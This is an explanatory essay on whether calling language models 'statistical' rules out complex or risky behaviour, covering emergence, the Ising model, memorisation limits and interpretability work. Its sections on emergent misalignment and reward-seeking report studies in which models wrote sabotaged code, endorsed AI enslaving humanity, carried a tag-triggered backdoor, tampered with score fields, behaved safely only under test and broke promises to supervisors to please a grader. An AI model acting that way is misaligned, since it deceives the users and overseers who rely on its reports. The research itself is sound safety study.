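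Some critics of the phrase say that brains are also "just predictors". Alexander relies on predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect and adjusts itself when it is wrong. He calls this a very close analogue of next-token prediction, though not an exact one. The comparison depends on how much of the brain works this way, which is far from settled in neuroscience. Even if all of it does, a brain might learn different things from predicting what it will see when you let go of a cup than a language model learns from predicting text about cups.

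Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that human cognition involves a good deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning, yet nobody concludes that people don't understand anything. So learning from patterns doesn't rule out understanding, whatever else the brain may be doing.

None of this shows that language models have any of the abilities brains have. A sandcastle can also be described as just particles, and it cannot plan. People can be sure that a description of the brain in terms of neurons leaves something out because they already know that brains can think and plan, but nobody has that prior knowledge about language models.

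Sceptics can also point to differences between models and people that might matter. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), two linguists who think that language models have a lot to teach their field, first set out the opposing arguments in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. One is that the models have a very different architecture from people and learn from far more data. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words, roughly a thousandth of Llama 3.1's training text. This affects how to interpret a test result. A student who correctly answers an exam question they have never seen has probably worked out the answer, but a model may have seen the question, or several very similar ones, in its training text. Sceptics can therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence from a model than from a person.

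Futrell and Mahowald also describe an argument that compares neural networks to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the movements of the planets by adding circles to circles. With enough circles, this method can reproduce any path, so its success revealed nothing about why planets move as they do. If a neural network can likewise approximate any pattern, its success with language may reveal nothing about language. Futrell and Mahowald consider this argument short-sighted, because experiments show that trained models learn a good deal of real linguistic structure. But it is a fair response to anyone who relies on the universality theorems alone. If the term "language model" excludes no computation, then the term gives us no reason to expect any particular ability either.

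### Contrasts that make "statistical" informative

The word "statistical" is more useful when the speaker says what the alternative is, such as a system with some contact with the world. People learn what a hammer is partly by using one, whereas a model that trains only on text has only other words to go on. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story, retold by Goldstein and Levinstein, about an extremely intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. Then somebody on the islands invents a catapult and starts to talk about it. According to the sceptic, the octopus can't understand what the catapult is or predict how it works, because it has never seen anything on land.

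Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what to say about the octopus, but they think it might infer quite a lot, much as scientists infer microscopic things from visible effects. They also observe that the objection applies only to some models. Many now take in images as well as text, and a few control robot arms. Adding a camera removes at least part of the limitation, yet the system remains just as statistical. The sceptic has found a problem with text-only training, and it would be clearer to call it that.

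The word "statistical" can also contrast a model with a system of explicit rules. Futrell and Mahowald trace this contrast to Chomsky's work in the 1950s. He observed that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. Since presumably neither sequence had ever occurred in English, he argued that any statistical model would treat the two as equally un-English, whereas a set of grammatical rules would tell them apart. In this sense, calling a model "statistical" implies that it can't make such distinctions, and researchers have been able to test whether that is true.

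Chomsky was right that being grammatical is different from being probable. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because its words are rarer. A fairer test changes only the grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned that verbs agree with their subjects should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though "cabinet" is the nearer noun. GPT-2 gave the grammatical verb the higher probability in all but a few sentences of this type. As recently as 2011, some linguists in Chomsky's tradition doubted that recurrent neural networks, a forerunner of the transformer, could be much more powerful than bigram models.

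The contrast with explicit rules also matters for risk, but it hardly favours the sceptic. If a bank's software refuses a payment because of a rule a programmer wrote, an engineer can read the rule and work out which other payments it will stop. A language model's developers cannot predict its behaviour this way, because they have no such rule to read.

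## How statistical systems come to behave in complex and unplanned ways

Some systems, including some statistical ones, follow very short rules and still behave in ways that surprise the people who wrote those rules. Sceptics who treat "statistical" as if it meant "simple" tend to overlook such cases. They may also assume that a system that only computes probabilities can do only what its makers put into it, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

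### Complex, emergent, unpredicted and unplanned behaviour

Behaviour is complex if it arises from many interacting parts and has no short description. It is emergent if the whole system behaves in an organised way that its parts don't on their own. It is unpredicted if nobody forecast it, which depends on the observers and can change with a better theory. It is unplanned if the developers neither specified nor intended it.

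A jam on a busy motorway can travel backwards although every car is driving forwards. This movement is emergent and unplanned, but traffic engineers routinely predict it. If a payroll program underpays people because of a typing error, the underpayment is unplanned but not emergent. GPT-2 had a harmless ability that its developers had neither planned nor predicted. They reported in 2019 that it could translate a little French into English, which surprised them because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from its training text.

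The Victorian writer George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergence" in the 1870s, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), but much of the modern discussion goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out what large collections of particles will do. For example, an ammonia molecule turns inside out tens of billions of times a second, while a sugar molecule is big enough to stay left-handed or right-handed, even though the laws behind both favour neither. Anderson thought that each larger scale needs its own concepts, so biology is not just applied chemistry.

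The philosopher Mark Bedau defined emergence more exactly in 1997. A property of a whole is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the system. He illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and people found that number by running it. A weakly emergent property still follows from the parts, unlike a strongly emergent one, which would not follow from them even in principle.

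A language model's answer to a new question is probably weakly emergent by this definition, because usually the only way to find out what the model will write is to run it. But the output of many dull programs also meets the definition, so a behaviour can be weakly emergent without being impressive or worrying.

### Order from weighted coin tosses

The Game of Life involves no chance, so a sceptic could reply that it isn't a statistical system. The Ising model is one. The physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed it in 1920 as a simplified account of magnetism, and his student Ernst Ising studied it. Imagine a very large grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. Pick one at random. Let h be the number of its four neighbours that point up minus the number that point down, and let T be the temperature. Now toss a weighted coin, so that the magnet points up with probability

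P(up) = exp(h/T) / (exp(h/T) + exp(−h/T))

and down otherwise. Then pick another magnet and do the same, over and over. The formula is softmax with only two options, whose scores are h and −h. A language model's temperature setting has the same place in the formula and takes its name from physics.

Each magnet responds only to its four neighbours. At high temperatures, patches of agreement form and dissolve, and about half of the magnets point each way. Below a critical temperature of 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.27, a majority forms across the whole grid and lasts, so that magnets millions of places apart tend to agree. The exact solution for a very large grid gives these figures:

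| Temperature | Chance of pointing up if all four neighbours do | Chance if three of the four do | Share of magnets in the lasting majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 96% |
| 2.2 | 97.4% | 86.0% | 89% |
| 2.3 | 97.0% | 85.1% | no majority |
| 2.4 | 96.6% | 84.1% | no majority |

Between 2.2 and 2.3, the odds of the coin tosses change by less than one percentage point, but a majority of 89 per cent disappears. The rule doesn't favour up or down, so chance decides which direction the majority takes.

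Ernst Ising knew the rule his model magnets followed but still mispredicted how they would behave together. In the 1920s he solved the case of a single line of magnets, found no lasting majority pointing the same way at any temperature above zero, and concluded that a three-dimensional block would not have one either. Rudolf Peierls argued in 1936 that a flat grid does have one, and Lars Onsager solved the grid exactly in 1944. Better theory let physicists predict this order, but the order was still emergent.

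The Ising model is a statistical system with complex behaviour, so it refutes the claim that all statistical systems are simple. It also shows that a system can be organised even when each part behaves randomly, with weighted probabilities. It doesn't show that all statistical systems are complex, since a gas left alone in a sealed box spreads out evenly and stays that way. Nor does it show that a given language model is dangerous. Magnets don't plan or deceive, and sharing a formula with them doesn't mean that language models have a critical temperature. In the argument from statistics to safety, the example affects only those versions of premise 2 in which X is complex or organised behaviour.

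### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported what looked like critical points in language models. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, cites Anderson and calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. This definition compares models of different sizes instead of a whole with its parts, and it makes unpredictability part of what "emergent" means.

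Wei and colleagues found that language models can gain some abilities abruptly as they get larger. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion weights, when their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 68 billion. Many other tasks showed similar curves. If dangerous abilities also arrive this way, tests on a small model could give developers little warning about a larger one.

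In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises in equal steps from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the score rises from 0.1 per cent to 1.3, 11 and 60 per cent. A graph of the scores looks flat at first and then rises sharply, even though the model has improved steadily.

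Small tests also make abilities seem to emerge more suddenly than they do. A model that can answer 0.1 per cent of questions correctly will probably get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, and so will appear to have no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues used larger tests of arithmetic, smaller models scored above zero. When they gave partial credit, by counting how many tokens separated an answer from the correct one, scores improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities had appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

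This explains many of the reported jumps, though Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to rule out emergent abilities in language models. The finding is also less reassuring about risk than the word "mirage" suggests. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, and a program for breaking into a computer may be useless until every step works. For tasks like these, the all-or-nothing score matters in practice, and it does rise sharply. The smooth curve may help predict that rise.

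Sudden jumps in test scores as models grow are partly an artefact of how the tests are scored, but forecasting what a larger model will be able to do remains an unsolved problem for at least some tests. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on several tests stay at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss falls below a certain value, and that smoother scoring does not remove this threshold. In the same year, Schaeffer and colleagues studied multiple-choice tests, where a model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the particular wrong answers on offer, as well as to the right one. The probabilities of those wrong answers are difficult to forecast.

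A more basic objection is that none of these graphs shows emergence in Anderson's sense. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) draws on the science of complex systems and defines emergence as a system organising itself so that a few new quantities can replace a great many details. In the Ising model, for example, the size of the majority summarises millions of magnets, so physicists can reason about them without following each one. A rise in a test score, whether smooth, sudden or surprising, is not evidence for or against such reorganisation.

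Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish magnets, which form patterns out of very simple parts, from systems such as brains and language models, which take in a great deal of information from outside. If a language model does something impressive, the organisation behind it may already have been in the training text. To show that the ability is emergent, researchers would have to find a simpler description of what happens inside the model. They have looked for one by searching trained models for learned algorithms. Krakauer and colleagues separately ask whether language models have emergent intelligence, which they associate with doing more with less. A system that acquires each skill from an enormous amount of data could have many emergent abilities and still do poorly by that standard.

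### Training on insecure code

The claim that a statistical system does only what its makers planned is easier to test, because researchers can train a system for one thing and check what else it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two older cases in which a system learned something other than what its developers intended. A program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. A network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. That network was plainly statistical, and it was unreliable because it had found a real correlation that nobody wanted it to use.

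The best-known case in language models is from *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole but doesn't mention it. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what to do when bored or what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, meaning that the model acted against what its developers or users want. Some said AI should enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably the fairer figure.

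In the control runs, training on 6,000 examples of secure code did not produce this effect. Training on the same insecure code did not noticeably produce it either when the user said the code was for a computer security class. Both models trained on insecure code learned to write the same code, so the code alone can't explain the difference. The effect depended on whether the exchange looked like a betrayal of the user.

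Betley and colleagues also compared their model with a "jailbroken" one, whose training had stopped it from refusing harmful requests. The jailbroken model complied with such requests much more often than theirs did, but seldom volunteered anything sinister in answer to ordinary questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also stresses that a model can keep refusing directly harmful requests while it becomes more misaligned elsewhere. A company that checked only for refusals could therefore miss the problem. In another version of Betley and colleagues' experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only if a certain tag appeared in the request. The resulting model was misaligned when the tag was present and seemed normal otherwise.

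The researchers deliberately trained the model on insecure code, but they did not plan the effect on its opinions, which they discovered by accident while studying something else. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising.

The effect also appears in models other than GPT-4o and with training data other than computer code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes later experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports had the same effect on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In some of these experiments, researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a tiny addition to the weights that is about the smallest the method allows.

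Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation in 2025. Inside an affected model, they found a pattern of activity that was strongest on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment. This suggests that pretraining, which includes predicting what all sorts of people will say, gives a model something like a stock of characters. A bad character would give users bad code without warning, so training a model to do this strengthens that character as a whole. The explanation is statistical, because in human writing people who sabotage others' software tend to have other vices.

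It doesn't fully explain why a model adopts the whole character when it could learn just the one bad habit. Anna Soligo and colleagues found a narrow solution of this kind by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the model's answers on other subjects drifted from the original ones. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and seems to reach the broad solution more readily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find another solution, but no strong run had both better behaviour on other subjects and a similar or lower training loss.

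Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict how misaligned a model's answer to each test question would be after the narrow training. They used recordings of the model's internal activity as it read the questions before that training. Researchers may therefore learn to predict this effect, as they did with the Ising model's magnetism, though it would still be unplanned.

### Reward-seeking

The researchers in these experiments deliberately chose harmful training examples, but reinforcement learning can produce unplanned behaviour even when every example is harmless. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs are scored by a grader, such as a set of automatic tests. Since the grader only approximates what the developers want, a model may learn to produce outputs that score well but aren't what the developers want.

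*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes simple cases from four controlled environments. Models learned to copy text because it improved an automatic score, to overstate how likely their answers were to be right, and to alter a score field that the researchers had left exposed. Some learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests. In some cases the model's ordinary performance held steady or improved as the shortcut became more common, so a developer who tracked only ordinary performance would not have noticed the shortcut.

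Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to measure something more general than these particular tricks. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it has learned the grader rewards. This definition doesn't require reward to be the model's ultimate goal. Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one then do the same things.

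The researchers separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy writes in the style that its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is reward-seeking, at least on those tasks.

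Simpler designs had failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, models extended it to the other parties. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers also avoided putting the grader's preference in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and behaved accordingly.

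They measured the gap between the two copies as a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate in copy 1) − logit(rate in copy 2), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here "rate" is how often a copy uses the compact style. The logarithm corrects for how little room a rate close to 100 per cent has to rise. On this scale, an increase from 90 to 99 per cent counts as much as one from 10 to 55.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to how that version was trained. They may be right, but they have still validated the method less well for users than for the grader or the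 leadership.

They then applied it to four stages of reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 model, in a run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to follow the grader rose during training. The rise was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, whereas they should also have grown if the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better.

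The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. After reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, it did so 9 per cent of the time. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was so explicit, the model's reasoning includes both the leadership's rule against lying and the conclusion that the grader only runs automatic tests. The model then makes the promise and breaks it.

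Because these were altered copies of unreleased versions, full of invented facts, the experiment can't show how often a finished product behaves like this. But unaltered models also show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. They also tested models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15.

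### Why traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning works a little like selective breeding. Suppose a model shows some habit in 10 per cent of its attempts at a task, and attempts with the habit succeed 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the others. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the habit appears in 15 per cent of attempts after one round and 92 per cent after ten. The developers rewarded only success and may not know the habit exists.

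Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Researchers now argue about these pressures mostly in words, and the framework is meant to give them quantities they can test. If they know which pressure is spreading a bad trait, they can try to remove the cause instead of training against each symptom.

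The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments. Suppose a company has enough computing for 1,000 rounds of training. If it uses them all in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If it spreads them evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one can be reinforced about ten times, but a habit that helps everywhere, such as working out what the grader checks, can still be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model of this process, similarly concludes that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The model is deliberately simple, and the post presents the link with variety as a hypothesis.

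The same reasoning should apply to good habits, since reading instructions carefully also helps everywhere. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. Behavior also improved in situations they had not trained on. Narrow training can therefore have good broad effects too, and developers can sometimes use them.

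Not every model becomes a reward-seeker. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes a course project that tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR (reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check). The effect did not appear. A single small project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. One possible explanation is that Olmo 3's training was shorter or less varied than o3's. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same model on different numbers of environments.

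## What a model learns by predicting text

Reinforcement learning makes some behaviors more common and others rarer, but it starts from whatever the model learned in pretraining. The claim that language models track only surface correlations is mostly about pretraining. Simple arithmetic rules out the crudest version of this claim, that a model stores pieces of text and repeats them with a few words changed. Researchers have had to look inside models to find out what the models do instead.

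### How much a model can store

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. Physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random tokens to measure how much a language model can hold. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random tokens have no pattern, so a model can only beat chance by memorising them. Writing down one of these tokens takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. A compression program that uses the model's predictions can write the token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it. When the model has memorised the token, p is close to 1 and the program needs almost no bits, so the model must hold nearly all of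 the 11 bits. As the researchers made the dataset larger, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (or weight).

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. A table with a single yes-or-no entry for every 20-token sequence would need 10⁹⁴ bits, about 3 × 10⁸¹ times as many.

The model doesn't have room for its training text either. Storing that text would be enough for a model that only repeats what it has seen, since nearly all the sequences in the table are gibberish and could be left out. Suppose the model trains on 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Llama 3.1 did. It then has a capacity of 0.24 bits per training token, but recording one token out of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. Without compression, the model could hold about 1.5 per cent of its training text. It could hold more by compressing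 the text, but compression works by exploiting regularities, so the model would have to learn those regularities as well as a list of sequences.

Morris and colleagues measured the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter on models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with a trillion is a big extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites it alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, and a similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only 0.78. Lower figures strengthen the argument. Even if the true figure were higher, developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which can't hold more than 16 bits, and that would give the model only about one bit per training token.

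Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text with duplicates removed. The models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. With still more data, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. One theory is that a model with no room left has to share storage between passages, and it can only share what they have in common. When given the first 32 tokens of a passage, models trained on enough data were no more likely to continue it word for word if it came from the training set than if it was new. A verbatim continuation is therefore weak evidence of copying, at least for text that appears only once. Models do recite famous texts, which appear many times in real training data.

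This doesn't prove that models understand anything, since a program that makes zip files also compresses text. The arithmetic rules out the idea that models work like Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine with a stored reply to everything. But it's compatible with a more careful sceptical view, in which the model has compressed its training text into an enormous number of shallow associations between words.

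### The board inside an Othello model

To test that view, researchers need a case where they know exactly what lies behind the text, such as the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the contents of several squares, which a list of past moves doesn't record.

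Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small GPT-style network on about 20 million games of Othello, each written as a list of moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet the move it ranked most likely was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that started with a particular one of Othello's four legal opening moves. When tested on the excluded games, that copy still made only about two errors in 10,000 predictions.

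Next they trained a much smaller network, known as a probe, to work out what was on each square from the numbers inside the first network. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe trained on a network with random weights was wrong about 26 per cent of the time.

A probe can pick up information that a network contains but never uses, so the researchers also intervened. Partway through a game, they adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. If the network had been working from the list of moves alone, its predictions should still have fitted the old board. The method worked equally well for boards that can't arise in legal play, which no training game could have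 contained.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with a story. You are playing Othello and calling out the moves, and a bird outside starts calling out moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. You go outside and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your game. Li and colleagues did the equivalent of swapping a seed when they changed the model's internal representation of the board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match.

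*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed why the first researchers needed a fairly complicated probe. They had looked for black and white discs, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those categories, a simple probe was enough, and adding a list of numbers to the network's internal state could control its moves. Yuan and Søgaard got similar results with other models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without using labelled examples.

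These experiments refute the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can never represent what the sequences are about. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the network learned from millions of games. Ordinary text describes a much messier world, so the experiments don't show how much of that world a chatbot represents.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers found a representation in the Othello network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues went further and worked out a whole procedure that a network had learned. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine is two, and on this one 100 + 20 is 7. The network trained on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions and learned to give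 a probability to each of the 113 possible answers.

The network had learned to do this with trigonometry. It places each number a on a circle by representing it as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It can then find the position of the sum from an identity that many people learn at school:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every possible answer c by adding up the following cosine for a handful of values of k:

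score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For the right answer every cosine is 1, so no other answer can score higher. The network needs several values of k because a single one may separate the answers poorly. For the number next to the right answer, the cosine is 0.998 when k is 1, which is almost the same as for the right answer, but −0.94 when k is 50.

Nobody programmed this method into the network. The researchers confirmed that the network uses it by removing the relevant frequencies from its calculations, which ruined its answers, and then removing everything else instead, which did not.

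Early in training, the same network had memorised its answers, and for a long time it answered the training questions perfectly but did badly on all the others. Then its accuracy on the others rose sharply, a pattern researchers call grokking. Measurements inside the network showed that the trigonometric procedure had been developing gradually before the rise. A sceptic and a critic who examined this network at different times could have reached opposite conclusions, and both would have been right. Small changes to the design can also lead to a different procedure, such as the one Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 in networks that solved the same kind of problem.

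### Rhymes, sums and line breaks in Claude

Networks this small each learn one thing. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied the inner workings of a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation made of "features", patterns of activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features led to a given output, then strengthened or suppressed some of them in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

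In one experiment, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. A model that considered only the next word would not choose a rhyme until it reached the end of the second line. Claude normally ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they put in a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

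So Claude was like the student who decides to ask for money before writing "send". This affects Saba's argument, which relies on language models being unable to carry out plans. Choosing a rhyme one line ahead is very modest planning, and it doesn't involve checking anything in the outside world. But it shows that a model that produces one token at a time can choose how a line will end before writing it.

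The researchers also asked Claude to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the answer was about 92. Another computed that it must end in 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is what Claude answered. Some of these features were also active in other kinds of text, such as academic citations where the year can be worked out from the volume number. That is hard to explain if Claude had just memorised a list of sums. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, which is how people usually explain addition but not the method Claude had used.

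A later Anthropic study of how the same model decides where to break lines of fixed width found the curved representation of character counts described earlier. The task is difficult because the model receives tokens, and the input doesn't include the number of letters in each. The model has to have learned the length of each token, add these lengths up, infer the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. The study also found that Claude's counting procedure, though real, was subject to something like optical illusions. Certain character sequences that would not bother a person counting letters, such as a pair of @ signs, could disrupt the count and make Claude break the line in the wrong place.

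All the Claude findings warrant some caution. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published cases are successes, and the other prompts may involve messier processes.

### Good predictions without the right law

Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from a study of planetary orbits. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

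The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. It predicted planetary positions in unfamiliar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. They then tested what it had learned by giving it a new task with very little data. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples to new cases in one way rather than another. Someone who knows Newton's law needs only a few examples of the force on a planet to predict the rest. If the transformer had learned something equivalent, a few examples should have been enough for it too.

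It did not. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 1 per cent of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the others poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In three of them, the force didn't depend on distance. A simpler learner given the true masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law every time, so the task was possible.

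The test may have been unfair, because a planet much lighter than its sun follows practically the same orbit whatever it weighs, so a model trained only on positions can't learn the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two force measurements from every test system in the training data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula recovered from that model was simpler but still wrong, with a force that shrank exponentially with distance.

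Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They labelled board positions 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and one without that training scored 0.71. The trained transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. They think this is because it tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had kept enough of the board to predict the next move.

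This contradicts Li and colleagues less directly than it seems to. They showed that a network uses information about the board when it does the task it was trained on, while Vafa and colleagues showed that the network doesn't readily use the board as the basis for a new task. Similarly, a taxi driver may know how to get between any two addresses and still be unable to draw an accurate map. That is fine for most purposes, but not when a flood closes half of the roads and the driver has to work out new routes.

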